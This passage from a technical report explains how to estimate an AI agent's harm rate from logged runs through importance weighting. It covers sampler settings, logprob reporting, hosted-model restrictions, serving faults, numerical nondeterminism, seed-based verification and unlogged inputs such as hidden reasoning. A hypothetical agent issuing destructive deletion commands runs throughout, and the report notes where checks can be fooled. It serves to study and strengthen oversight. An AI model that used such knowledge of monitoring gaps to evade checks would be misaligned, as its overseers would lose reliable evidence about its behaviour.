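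| Minimum length and logit bias | Forbids ending too early; adds a chosen constant to $z_i$ |
| Repetition penalty $r$ | Divides a positive $z_i$ by $r$, or multiplies a negative one by $r$, if the token has already appeared |
| Frequency and presence penalties | Subtract $\alpha c_i$, and $\beta$ if $c_i > 0$, where $c_i$ counts the token's uses in the output so far |
| Temperature $T$ | Divides $z_i$ by $T$ |
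| Min-p | Removes the token if its probability is below a chosen fraction of the likeliest token's |
| Top-k | Removes the token unless it is among the $k$ likeliest |
| Top-p | Keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and removes the rest |

Let $z'_i$ be the score after the biases and penalties, and $S$ the set of tokens that remain. The propensity of a token in $S$ is

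$$\mu(i \mid h) = \frac{e^{z'_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z'_j/T}},$$

and the propensity of every other token is zero.

A temperature $T$ below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. With two options, it raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of zero, the engine always takes the highest-scoring token, so the log contains no alternatives.

Penalties are harder to correct for afterwards because they depend on the text so far. Suppose the destructive command in the running example begins with a token that has a raw probability of 4%. A presence penalty of 0.7 lowers this to 2%, but only in runs where the agent has already written that token.

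The order of the sampling steps also matters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampling algorithm that applies top-k and top-p to the raw scores and then applies the temperature. Suppose a command has a raw probability of 6% and the safe choice has 94%, with a temperature of 0.82 and a top-p of 0.95. If top-p comes first, the safe choice falls short of the 95% threshold, so top-p keeps the command and the engine draws it about 3% of the time. If the temperature comes first, as in vLLM, the safe choice rises to about 97% and top-p removes the command. The two engines would have identical settings in the log.

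A developer can also force the output into a format, such as a schema for tool calls. AWS Neuron, which runs vLLM on Amazon's AI chips, does this by masking every token that would break the format before the engine draws the next one. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of calling the deletion tool, a 47% chance of calling a safe tool and a 50% chance of replying in plain text. If the format rules out plain text, the chance of a deletion doubles to 6%. For a call of several tokens, the propensity is the product of the token probabilities after masking. This generally differs from the probability that the unconstrained model writes that call given that it writes a valid one, because the mask rescales each token's probability without accounting for how likely the later tokens are to be valid.

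### Which probability the engine reports

By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before any of the steps in the table. The server option `--logprobs-mode` can switch these to "processed" values, which account for all of the steps. According to comments in vLLM's code, the older V0 engine reported values after penalties and temperature by default, so an upgrade could change the meaning of a log field without changing its name. The processed mode also changed when vLLM extended it to cover temperature, top-k and top-p, because reinforcement learning required the final values. An analyst therefore needs to know both the engine's version and its mode.

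SGLang, another open-source engine, has the opposite default. According to SGLang's *Environment variables*, it reports "post-sampling values" unless the operator sets `SGLANG_RETURN_ORIGINAL_LOGPROB`. If two teams log the same model with default settings, one on each engine, their propensities won't be comparable.

Even vLLM's processed values are wrong for requests at temperature zero. The engine always picks the top token, so that token's true probability is 100%, but the code still reports the probability given by the ordinary formula, such as 60%. An analyst who trusts this number would wrongly conclude that the other tokens had a 40% chance of being picked.

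A short test before logging starts can settle most of these questions. With top-k and temperature both set to 1, the engine can draw only one token at each step, so the correct propensity is always 100%. Any other value was computed before the truncation. Forced formats need a similar test, with a schema that allows only one answer, because vLLM's list of sampler steps doesn't include the mask that enforces the format.

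The settings in a request may also differ from the ones the engine used. vLLM loads default sampling settings from the model's own files, and so does SGLang, according to SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*. In one case that vLLM (2025) investigated, the files for Qwen2.5-VL set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1. Whatever temperature users requested, the engine would still draw the most likely token almost every time. A log of their requests would make the runs look more random than they were.

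### Effect on the harm estimate

In the running example, suppose the log records the destructive command's raw probability, 4%, but the sampler ran at a temperature of about 0.82. The raw odds are 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417. Raising them to the power 1/0.82 gives odds of 0.0207, or a probability of 2%. As in the first section, using 4% instead of 2% halves the weight on each logged deletion and lowers the estimated harm rate from 3.9% to 2.4%.

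The table shows the same mistake under other settings. The recorded probability is 4% in every row, and the new agent's true harm rate is 3.9%.

| Sampler setting | Actual probability of the destructive command | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4% | 3.9% |
| Temperature 0.82 | 2% | 2.4% |
| Temperature 1.25 | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Temperature 0 | 0% | 0.9% |

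Most of these errors make the agent look safer than it is. With top-p at 0.95, the safe choice alone fills the permitted 95%, so the engine can never draw the destructive command. Someone checking coverage from the recorded probabilities would see 4% for that command, which seems adequate, even though the log could never contain a deletion.

The error is larger for rarer actions. At a temperature of 0.82, a raw probability of 0.1% becomes about 0.02%, so the weight is too small by a factor of almost five instead of two.

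Using raw probabilities for both agents doesn't solve the problem. If the new agent also runs at 0.82 and deletes in 10% of runs, its raw probability is about 14%. The ratio of raw values is then 0.14/0.04, or about 3.5, which gives an estimated harm rate of 3.0%. Each agent's probability has to account for its own decoding settings, which are part of what the certificate covers.

An analyst who knows the temperature can sometimes repair a log of raw values. If temperature is the only setting in use, the correct probability is

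$$\mu_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The denominator requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but vLLM returns at most 20 alternatives per token by default. At temperatures below 1, these are usually enough. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability $R$ and none is likelier than $\ell$, they add at most $R\,\ell^{1/T-1}$ to the denominator. With $R$ = 1%, $\ell$ = 0.1% and $T$ = 0.82, that is about 0.002. Above a temperature of 1, this bound no longer holds, and thousands of very unlikely tokens can together make up a substantial share of the denominator. The denominator can't be estimated this way from a log that has only the drawn token's raw probability.

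### What hosted models disclose

All of this assumes that the developer controls the engine. But most developers reach the strongest models through a provider's interface, and providers have been removing both the settings and the probabilities from it.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request unless its reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support `none`, so they offer no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and log-probabilities appear to remain available there with reasoning turned off, but they can't substitute for the probabilities of an agent that reasons before it acts.

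Anthropic restricted its interface in stages. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted either temperature or top-p but not both (Anthropic, *Release Notes*). From Opus 4.7 on, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error (*Migration guide*). These models return no reasoning text by default and only a summary on request. On Opus 5.5, developers also can't turn reasoning off (*What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*).

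Fixed settings have the advantage that customers can't vary them between runs, but the default distribution isn't necessarily the raw one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the company's typical top-p threshold at the time. At 0.99, each drawn token's actual probability is up to 1% higher than its raw probability. The difference is negligible for one token, but over 300 tokens it can compound to a factor of 20. The threshold also removes some actions entirely, possibly including the rare, dangerous ones the certificate is about.

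An outside party who must certify an agent through such an interface can't compute importance weights from token probabilities. The provider could store the probabilities at each draw and share them, or compute the weights itself, but the certificate would then depend on the provider reporting accurately on its own sampler.

The outside party could also estimate the probability of a class of actions by restoring each logged context and drawing again, as described above. This works only while the provider still serves the same model with the same defaults. It is also harder on newer interfaces. Opus 5.5, for example, ties each block of reasoning to the model that produced it and to everything earlier in the conversation. If a request contains reasoning that the receiving model can't read, Anthropic's interface drops that reasoning and the request still succeeds. An auditor who replays a Claude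 Mythos log to Opus 5.5 would therefore measure how Opus 5.5 acts without the earlier reasoning. The auditor should turn on the optional setting that makes the interface report what it dropped.

The remaining options do not require probabilities from the provider. A developer can randomize in the harness, for example by assigning each run to one of two models with a known probability, or test the new agent directly.

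### Which model answered, and how much it reasoned

The name in a request doesn't always identify the model. In OpenAI's interface, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. If a provider points an alias at a new version, runs from before and after the change have the same label but different propensities. Anthropic, by contrast, describes `claude-opus-5` as a fixed identifier.

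A single run can also involve more than one model. When a safety classifier declines a request to Opus 5, Anthropic offers an automatic fallback that sends the request to another model, such as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity refusals. If $\rho(m \mid x)$ is the probability that model $m$ answers, the agent's propensity is the mixture

$$\mu(a \mid x) = \sum_m \rho(m \mid x)\,\mu_m(a \mid x).$$

Suppose the fallback model answers 10% of runs and deletes in 11% of them, while the first model answers the rest and deletes in 1%. The agent then deletes in 2% of all runs, as in the running example. If the analyst attributes every run to the first model, the weight on a deletion doubles to 10 and the estimated harm rate rises to 6.9%, so an agent that meets the 5% ceiling fails. Fallbacks matter especially because they happen on requests that a classifier flags as dangerous, and a harm certificate depends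 most on those requests.

If the log identifies the model that answered, the analyst can use that model's probability for the action, provided the choice of model depended only on recorded input. This condition fails if a classifier switches models in response to what the first model has already written.

Intermediaries can handle settings differently from the model's developer. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own interface returns an error. A developer's log could therefore contain a temperature of 0.2 that had no effect. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of the two settings for reasoning effort on recent Claude models. The same open-weight model can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the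 developer of Kimi K2, in which some vendors' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it acts, which can change what it does. The default is high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5. At the same setting, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5. OpenAI lets developers change the effort mid-conversation, so one value per run is not enough. The log needs the effort setting for every model call, including calls that used the default.

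Some settings may also select among several answers. OpenAI's pro mode does "more model work" and returns a single final answer. If a system draws several answers and chooses one, the token probabilities of the chosen answer no longer give its propensity. Suppose a harness draws three commands independently and follows the majority. If each has a 2% chance of being destructive, the propensity for a destructive action is only 0.12%. The analyst can compute this only if the log contains the number of draws and the selection rule.

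### Serving faults

The propensity can be wrong even when all the settings are right, because the engine may not follow them. Anthropic found three such faults in its own service in August and September 2025.

The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version with a longer context. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. In a run with many steps, the errors in the ratios therefore accumulate instead of averaging out.

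The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in the code that finds the most likely tokens, and it sometimes excluded the most likely one. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear.

Removing the most likely token could badly distort a certificate. If it happened at the decision in the running example, the agent would lose the safe choice and always delete, while the log would still give the raw probability of deletion, 2%. If this affected 1% of the 10,000 runs, the log would contain about 298 deletions instead of 200, and the new agent's estimated harm rate would rise from 3.9% to 5.4%.

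Recomputing the probabilities later on a repaired engine would not reveal the error, since the repaired engine would also give 2%. Processed log-probabilities would reveal it only if the engine computed them after the faulty step. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An analyst can use the provider's incident reports to exclude runs from the affected periods, provided the remaining runs still represent future use. Replays from a stored random seed and statistical tests on the weights can catch some unreported faults, and later sections describe both.

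### What to record at the moment of drawing

The most important field is the probability of the drawn token after all sampling settings have been applied. In vLLM, this means running the server in `processed_logprobs` mode and requesting log-probabilities with every call. The most likely alternative tokens are also worth storing. In this mode, any token that the filters removed has a probability of zero, so the stored alternatives are direct evidence of what the agent could have done instead.

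Storage is seldom a good reason to leave these fields out. At four bytes per token, the probabilities of the drawn tokens for 10,000 runs of 2,000 tokens take 80 megabytes. Adding 20 alternatives per token, with their identifiers, brings the total to about 3.4 gigabytes.

| Field | Can someone reconstruct it later? |
|---|---|
| Final probability of each drawn token, and of the likeliest alternatives | Only with the model's weights, the exact context and the correct settings, and then only approximately because of numerical noise |
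| Token identifiers of the prompt and the output | Usually from the text, with the errors described in the previous section |
| Decoding settings that the engine actually applied | From saved server and model files, but not from the request alone |
| Output schema, available tools and any forced tool choice | From saved versions of the harness |
| Model and version that answered | Not if an alias, router or fallback concealed it |
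| Reasoning effort and mode for each call | Only if the request set them or the provider's defaults for that date are known |
| Number of answers drawn and the rule for choosing one | From saved versions of the harness, but not if the provider made the choice |
| Engine version, log-probability mode, numerical precision and hardware | From deployment records |
| Random seed | No |
| Time, request identifier and server | No |

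Common logging tools capture only part of this list. The most widely shared format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each model call as a "span" with named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend, but do not require, fields for temperature, top-k and the frequency and presence penalties, so a log can follow the standard and contain none of them. The conventions still have the status "development", so field names may change.

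These fields hold the values in the request. If a request leaves out the temperature, or an intermediary ignores it, the span doesn't show which temperature the engine used. OpenTelemetry also has a field for the requested seed. It records the requested model and the responding model separately, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warn that the recorded provider may not be the actual one. Traceloop's OpenLLMetry, a set of logging tools built on OpenTelemetry, also records both models, along with temperature, top-p, prompts and completions. None of these fields contains the probability of a drawn token, so a developer who wants to certify an agent later has to add it.

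The engines don't supply the missing records by default. vLLM logs requests only if the operator turns logging on. It then records each request's identifier and parameters at the normal level of detail, and adds the prompt's text and tokens only at the debugging level. Logging the outputs requires a separate option, which is also off by default.

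## Recomputing action probabilities when inference is not reproducible

If a log holds the text of each run but not the action probabilities, a developer who still has the old model can try to recompute them. The inference engine reads a logged run in one pass and returns the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is quick, because engines often read existing text three to five times faster than they write new text. But the result is rarely the exact probability the sampler used, even when the weights, settings and tokens all match. The error for a single token is usually tiny. Whether it matters for a certificate depends on how many tokens make up an action and whether their errors have the same sign.

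### Why the same model gives different probabilities

A model's score for a token comes from many long sums, which the hardware computes with limited precision. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

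The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. An engine processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, the engine may split each sum across several cores to keep them busy, then add up the partial results. The probability of a token in one user's run can therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers to the same request. The company also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got identical results each time, which is evidence against the more common explanation that the variation arises because cores finish in an unpredictable order.

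Recomputation can also change the order of addition because it reads the whole text at once, whereas the engine originally generated one token at a time and cached its earlier work. Unless the engine's code prevents it, the two procedures group the sums differently, so rerunning the log on an idle server doesn't solve the problem.

To show the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per answer. The answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant parts of the engine with batch-invariant kernels, routines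 that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Recomputation avoids this kind of divergence because the logged tokens are fixed. The relevant quantity is how much a token's probability changes when everything before it stays the same. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this for four models by running test questions alongside other prompts that varied. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 and 1.

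That sounds reassuring for rare, dangerous actions, but an importance weight depends on the relative error. Suppose the two computations differ by $\varepsilon$ in a token's log-odds. If the sampler's probability is $q$ and the recomputed one is $p$, then Yu, Zhao and colleagues show that

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a probability of 2% and one of 98% both change by about 0.1 percentage points. That is a relative error of 5% for the 2% token and 0.1% for the 98% token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues also found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly varies with the token's probability, so improbable tokens have the largest relative errors.

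### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning involves the same recomputation, so it provides direct measurements of the mismatch. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the text, and separate training software then computes the probabilities of its tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* that log-probabilities from an unmodified vLLM engine were on average 0.0008 higher per token than those from the trainer. Thinking Machines Lab reports about 0.001 for a different model. Both engines used ordinary 16-bit numbers. Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, widens the gap. With an 8-bit sampler, Li, Zhou and Lan measured about 0.02 per token, and on long responses the errors added up to 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000 in probability.

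Averages also hide large errors on single tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports log-probability gaps close to 1.0 on some tokens, which means the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7. In one example, the sampler wrote "The problem states that", but the trainer's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon. The largest errors occur in mixture-of-experts models, where a small rounding difference can send a token through different subnetworks. These models produced the extreme ratios described earlier.

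A gap can also arise because the two engines use different weights. In training, the sampler often runs on weights that are several updates old. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two causes by computing a third probability, $p_{\text{old}}$, with the trainer's software but the sampler's weights:

$$\log p - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p - \log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{different weights}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

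The numerical part stayed roughly constant throughout training. The part due to stale weights grew by two orders of magnitude.

Importance weighting could correct for stale weights only until the effective sample size fell below half the batch, the failure described earlier. On Qwen3-1.7B, this happened at training step 11, with an average gap of 0.15 per token. By step 30, the model had moved 152 times as far from a correctly trained one as two correctly trained models typically are from each other. A certificate doesn't always need an effective sample size of at least half the runs, since 10,000 runs with an effective sample size of 4,000 can still give a useful estimate. But the result shows that recomputing propensities from the wrong checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) can introduce large errors, because only 11 updates produced a gap nearly 200 times the usual numerical one.

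A small average gap does not prove that a recomputation is safe. The study with the zero-mismatch reference compared ordinary training with training on VeXact, an engine built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. When the trainer recomputed the sampler's probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, but the usual measures of divergence stayed close to those of the VeXact run. One reason they stayed close is that positive and negative errors cancel in a signed average.

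Successful training also doesn't prove that recomputed probabilities are accurate enough for importance weighting. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher on text the model itself wrote. One model still trained successfully with a log-probability gap more than 200 times the standard engine's, or about 0.16 per token. Over a 20-token command, a constant error of that size would change the importance weight by a factor of about 25.

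### How token errors add up

The log-probability of an action is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so their errors add up too. If every recomputed log-probability is too low by 0.001, the total for a 2,000-token action is too low by 2, and the weight is too large by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If every one is too high by 0.001, the weight is too small by the same factor, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

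Independent random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The table shows the factor by which a weight would typically be wrong, which for random errors is one standard deviation.

| Error in each token's log-probability | 20 tokens | 300 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.001 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 7.4 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
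| Random, standard deviation 0.04 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Constant, 0.02 | 1.49 | 403 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |

Text sampled from one distribution is on average more likely under that distribution than under any other, so random errors alone produce a positive average gap. The measured average of 0.0008 therefore does not mean that every token is off by that amount in the same direction. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04 would give about the same average, so the third row of the table is the realistic one for an ordinary 16-bit engine.

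Random errors on short actions do little damage, because they also average out across runs. Suppose server load raises the probability of the destructive command to 2.1% in half the runs and lowers it to 1.9% in the other half. A recomputed value of 2% gives all these runs a weight of 5, and the estimated harm rate is still correct on average. This assumes that load has no effect on harm. If a busy server also causes timeouts that leave files half-deleted, load is a hidden confounder.

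Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose a company served a quantized model and now wants to certify the same model at full precision. If the analyst computes both agents' action probabilities with the full-precision model, every importance weight is 1, and the result is an estimate of the quantized agent's harm rate, whatever the full-precision agent's rate is.

A constant error can show up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be 7.4 in the 2,000-token example. If all actions have the same length, dividing each weight by the average removes the error. If lengths vary, longer actions still get too much or too little weight, which biases the estimate when long actions are more or less harmful than short ones.

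For a short command from an ordinary 16-bit engine, the numerical error is usually negligible. In the running example, with a 20-token command, a constant error of 0.001 per token changes the 3.9% estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the estimate's standard error is about 0.4 points. Random errors of 0.04 also change the estimate by less than 0.1 points, because they average out over the 60 harmful deletions. The numerical error is also negligible when an analyst estimates the probability of a class of actions by drawing again, because 4,900 draws give a sampling error of 10%, which is much larger. But if thousands of tokens of reasoning count as part of the action, the numerical error can be larger than every other error in the certificate.

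### Checking a recomputation with the random seed

An analyst who recomputes propensities needs some assurance that the model and settings match the ones that produced the log. A saved random seed can provide it. To draw a token, vLLM and most other modern engines add random noise to the score of each candidate and take the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is noise drawn from a fixed Gumbel distribution. The seed determines all the noise, so a checker who has the seed can recompute the scores, add the same noise and predict which token the engine drew.

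Numerical differences seldom change the predicted action. In the running example, the safe choice scores 3.89 higher than the destructive command at a temperature of 1, so the engine draws the destructive command only when the noise raises its relative score by more than 3.89. If the recomputed lead is off by 0.01, the prediction changes only when the noise falls between the original and recomputed leads, which happens in about two runs in 10,000.

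Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. In their tests, over 98% of tokens generally matched the prediction, though the rate fell to 95–97% for one mixture-of-experts model on a different GPU or engine. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens matched, because a model is often nearly certain of its next token. So the method also measures how far each mismatched token fell short of the predicted one, and averages this over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the average distinguished a 4-bit quantized model from a correct one almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as 8-bit storage of the model's cache, required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

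The method was worse at detecting a temperature of 1.1 when the specification was 1.0. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues defined normal variation by pooling correct runs from two types of GPU, the A100 and the H200. The temperature change was too small to stand out from this variation, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% the method did no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. Restricting the comparison to identical hardware solved the problem. Using a simpler statistic, the average log-probability of the drawn tokens, also solved it, although someone who wants to cheat can manipulate that statistic.

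Even this small temperature error could change a certificate's result. In the running example, it would raise the estimated harm rate from 3.9% to 5.1%, just above the ceiling.

Seeds can also help detect sampler faults like the ones at Anthropic. Karvonen and colleagues simulated one by making the engine choose 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely candidates. They could detect this fault from the average score in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B they had to look only at the largest mismatches.

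The check applies to a batch of tokens as a whole. If 5,000 tokens pass, the configuration was probably right, but this does not establish that the sampler worked correctly on the 20 tokens the agent used to order one deletion. Running the check requires the model's weights and the sampling code, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them.

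### What to save, and what to do if nobody saved it

The best option is to save each action's probability when the action is drawn, because the logging policy's probability then doesn't need to be recomputed. The target policy's probability must still be computed, and the right engine for this is the one that will serve the new agent. In the VeXact experiments, the reward fell to about 0.4 even when the trainer used the sampler's recorded probabilities, because the other probability in each ratio still came from the trainer's software.

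The next best option is to save the seed and serve the model in a reproducible mode. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed fixes the sampling noise, while batch-invariant serving fixes the scores. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), both vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant kernels. The agent's behaviour still varies from run to run, provided the temperature is above zero and each run has its own seed. If every run uses the same seed, the draws are no longer independent, and the error bounds in the first section don't apply.

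The log must also describe the hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs that matched bit for bit, but small differences in the scores between an H100 and an A100. The number of GPUs that share a model also matters, because they add their partial results together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B with a fixed seed under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. On competition mathematics problems, the ordinary engine produced 12 different texts per problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to about eight on average, and adding the paper's new kernels, which also fix the order of addition across GPUs, reduced it to one. The full solution increased response times by 22–63%, which is a large slowdown if the only purpose is to recover a probability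 that the engine could have stored.

If the log has neither action probabilities nor a reproducible setup, the analyst can recompute the probabilities and add an allowance for error. Yu, Wang and colleagues describe a quick test that suits this purpose. One engine generates a small set of responses, a second computes the probabilities of the same tokens, and the analyst compares the two engines' probabilities. Checking six configurations took them 24 minutes on one GPU. For a certificate, the analyst would run the old agent in a sandbox under realistic server load, save the probabilities as the engine samples each token, and then recompute them. The analyst should examine the total error over a whole action, especially for rare and risky actions, rather than the average error per token.

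If this test supports the assumption that no recomputed weight is too small by more than a factor of $e^{\eta}$, the true harm rate is at most $e^{\eta}$ times the certificate's upper limit. In the running example, the normal approximation gave a limit of 4.55% before rounding, so the agent still meets the 5% ceiling with $\eta$ up to about 0.09. This allows a constant log-probability error of 0.001 per token over about 90 tokens. If a single token's log-probability can be off by 1.0, as in the VeXact measurements, the limit rises to about 12% and the agent fails.

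When the allowance is too large, or the old checkpoint no longer exists, the analyst cannot weight by token probabilities. The alternatives are to test the new agent directly or to randomize in the harness, as with a hosted model that returns no probabilities.

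## Finding what the agent saw that the log does not show

Recomputing an old agent's probabilities requires the model's exact input text, and logs often lack part of it. For example, if the system prompt is missing, the recomputed probability is wrong even with the right checkpoint and settings. The missing text can also be a hidden confounder. If it contained information the agent used about the situation, and that information is also related to the harm, the estimate can be wrong even when the analyst knows exactly how often the old agent took each action.

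### Two situations with the same log

The first section described a banner that showed whether a directory had a backup. A larger error arises when the old agent was careful where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose that half of the 10,000 runs in the running example were on scratch systems and half on production systems. The old agent's system prompt included this information, but the log does not contain the prompt. The new agent works without the prompt and deletes in 10% of all runs.

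| | Scratch systems | Production systems | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Old agent's probability of deleting | 3.8% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Logged deletions | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmful deletions | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Harm after a deletion | 26.3% | 100% | 30% |
| New agent's probability of deleting | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| New agent's true harm rate | 3.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |

The analyst sees only the last column of the log, which matches the running example, with 200 deletions, 60 of them harmful. Each deletion gets a weight of 5, and the estimate is again 3.9%, below the 5% ceiling, but the new agent's true harm rate is 7.2%. The log is consistent with both rates, so the rate is not identified, and more runs would not settle it.

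The old agent's caution causes the error. It rarely deleted anything in production, so 95% of the logged deletions hit scratch systems, where a deletion does less damage. If it had been less careful in production, the log would have better shown what deletions do there.

### When a missing input confounds

Let $u$ be the part of the agent's input that the log lacks, $\mu(a \mid x,u)$ the old agent's probability given its whole input, and $q(x,u,a)$ the chance of harm after action $a$. If the new agent does not read $u$, the error of the estimate at a visible input $x$ is

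$$\text{bias}(x) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_u\big(\mu(a \mid x,u),\,q(x,u,a)\big),$$

where $\mu(a \mid x)$ is the old agent's probability averaged over the missing text. For deletions in the example, this is 5 × (−0.0066), or −3.3 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 7.2% and 3.9%. The safe choice contributes nothing, because it causes harm 1% of the time on both kinds of system.

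The covariance is zero if the missing text did not change the agent's probabilities, or if the harm that follows each action does not vary with the text. A missing input can therefore confound only if it influenced the action and is also related to the harm other than through the action. The text need not cause the harm itself. For example, a prompt that names a production database is related to harm because it appears in runs where there is valuable data to destroy.

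Suppose instead that the missing prompt told the agent to delete files with `rm` rather than move them to a trash folder, and that the developer included it in a random half of the runs. The agent may then delete more often, but a given deletion destroys the same files with or without the prompt, so there is no confounding. There would be confounding if the developer included the prompt only on disposable test machines, where deletions do less harm.

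Confounding also depends on the choice of action unit. If the certificate weights one decision per run, everything the agent does afterwards counts as part of the environment. An unlogged instruction to skip checks could make a deletion more likely and also stop the agent from restoring the files later. That would confound the estimate even if the developer assigned the instruction at random. Weighting the later actions as well removes this source of confounding.

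### What logs leave out

By default, a log that follows OpenTelemetry, the common standard, leaves out almost everything the agent read. OpenTelemetry advises logging tools not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they take up space and may be sensitive. System instructions, the chat history sent to the model and tool definitions are all opt-in fields. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping a reference to it in the log, so the log remains complete only as long as the separately stored content does.

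Some instructions don't come from the agent's developer. A freeCodeCamp tutorial on analysing AI products from their logs gives the example of a business customer whose workspace has its own system prompt, which the product's logs may not contain. Coding agents also read instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` from the project they are working on. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to such files than earlier models, and recommends that developers audit them. Both the instructions in these files and the damage a deletion can do vary between projects.

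A log may identify the documents an agent retrieved without storing their text. OpenTelemetry's example of a retrieval record lists document identifiers and relevance scores but no text. If someone has edited a document since the run, its identifier may lead to a version the agent never read.

Memory files can also contain text that the agent saw but the log does not show. Anthropic offers a tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist across conversations in the developer's own storage. Claude reads them through tool calls, so a log with complete tool results contains the text. If the log keeps only the calls, the text Claude read may be lost, because later runs may have changed the file. Memory also violates the assumption of independent runs behind the bounds in the first section, because one mistaken note can affect every later run that reads it.

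When a long run outgrows the model's context, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. In OpenAI's interface, the summary is an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". It carries earlier state and reasoning forward, and after automatic compaction it also holds any tools that the developer added mid-conversation. OpenAI suggests that developers drop older items from later requests to save time. A log that kept only the latest request would then contain the encrypted summary but nothing that preceded it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a compaction feature in the company's developer kit that writes a readable summary instead. The developer can choose a different model to write the summary from the one that acts.

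An agent can keep using hidden reasoning throughout a run. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and that a different model writes the summaries available on request. Each block of reasoning comes with an encrypted copy of the full text. The developer sends that copy back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. OpenAI's models have reused reasoning from all earlier turns by default since GPT-5.6. An agent can therefore act at step 30 on a conclusion from step 3 that nobody outside the provider can read.

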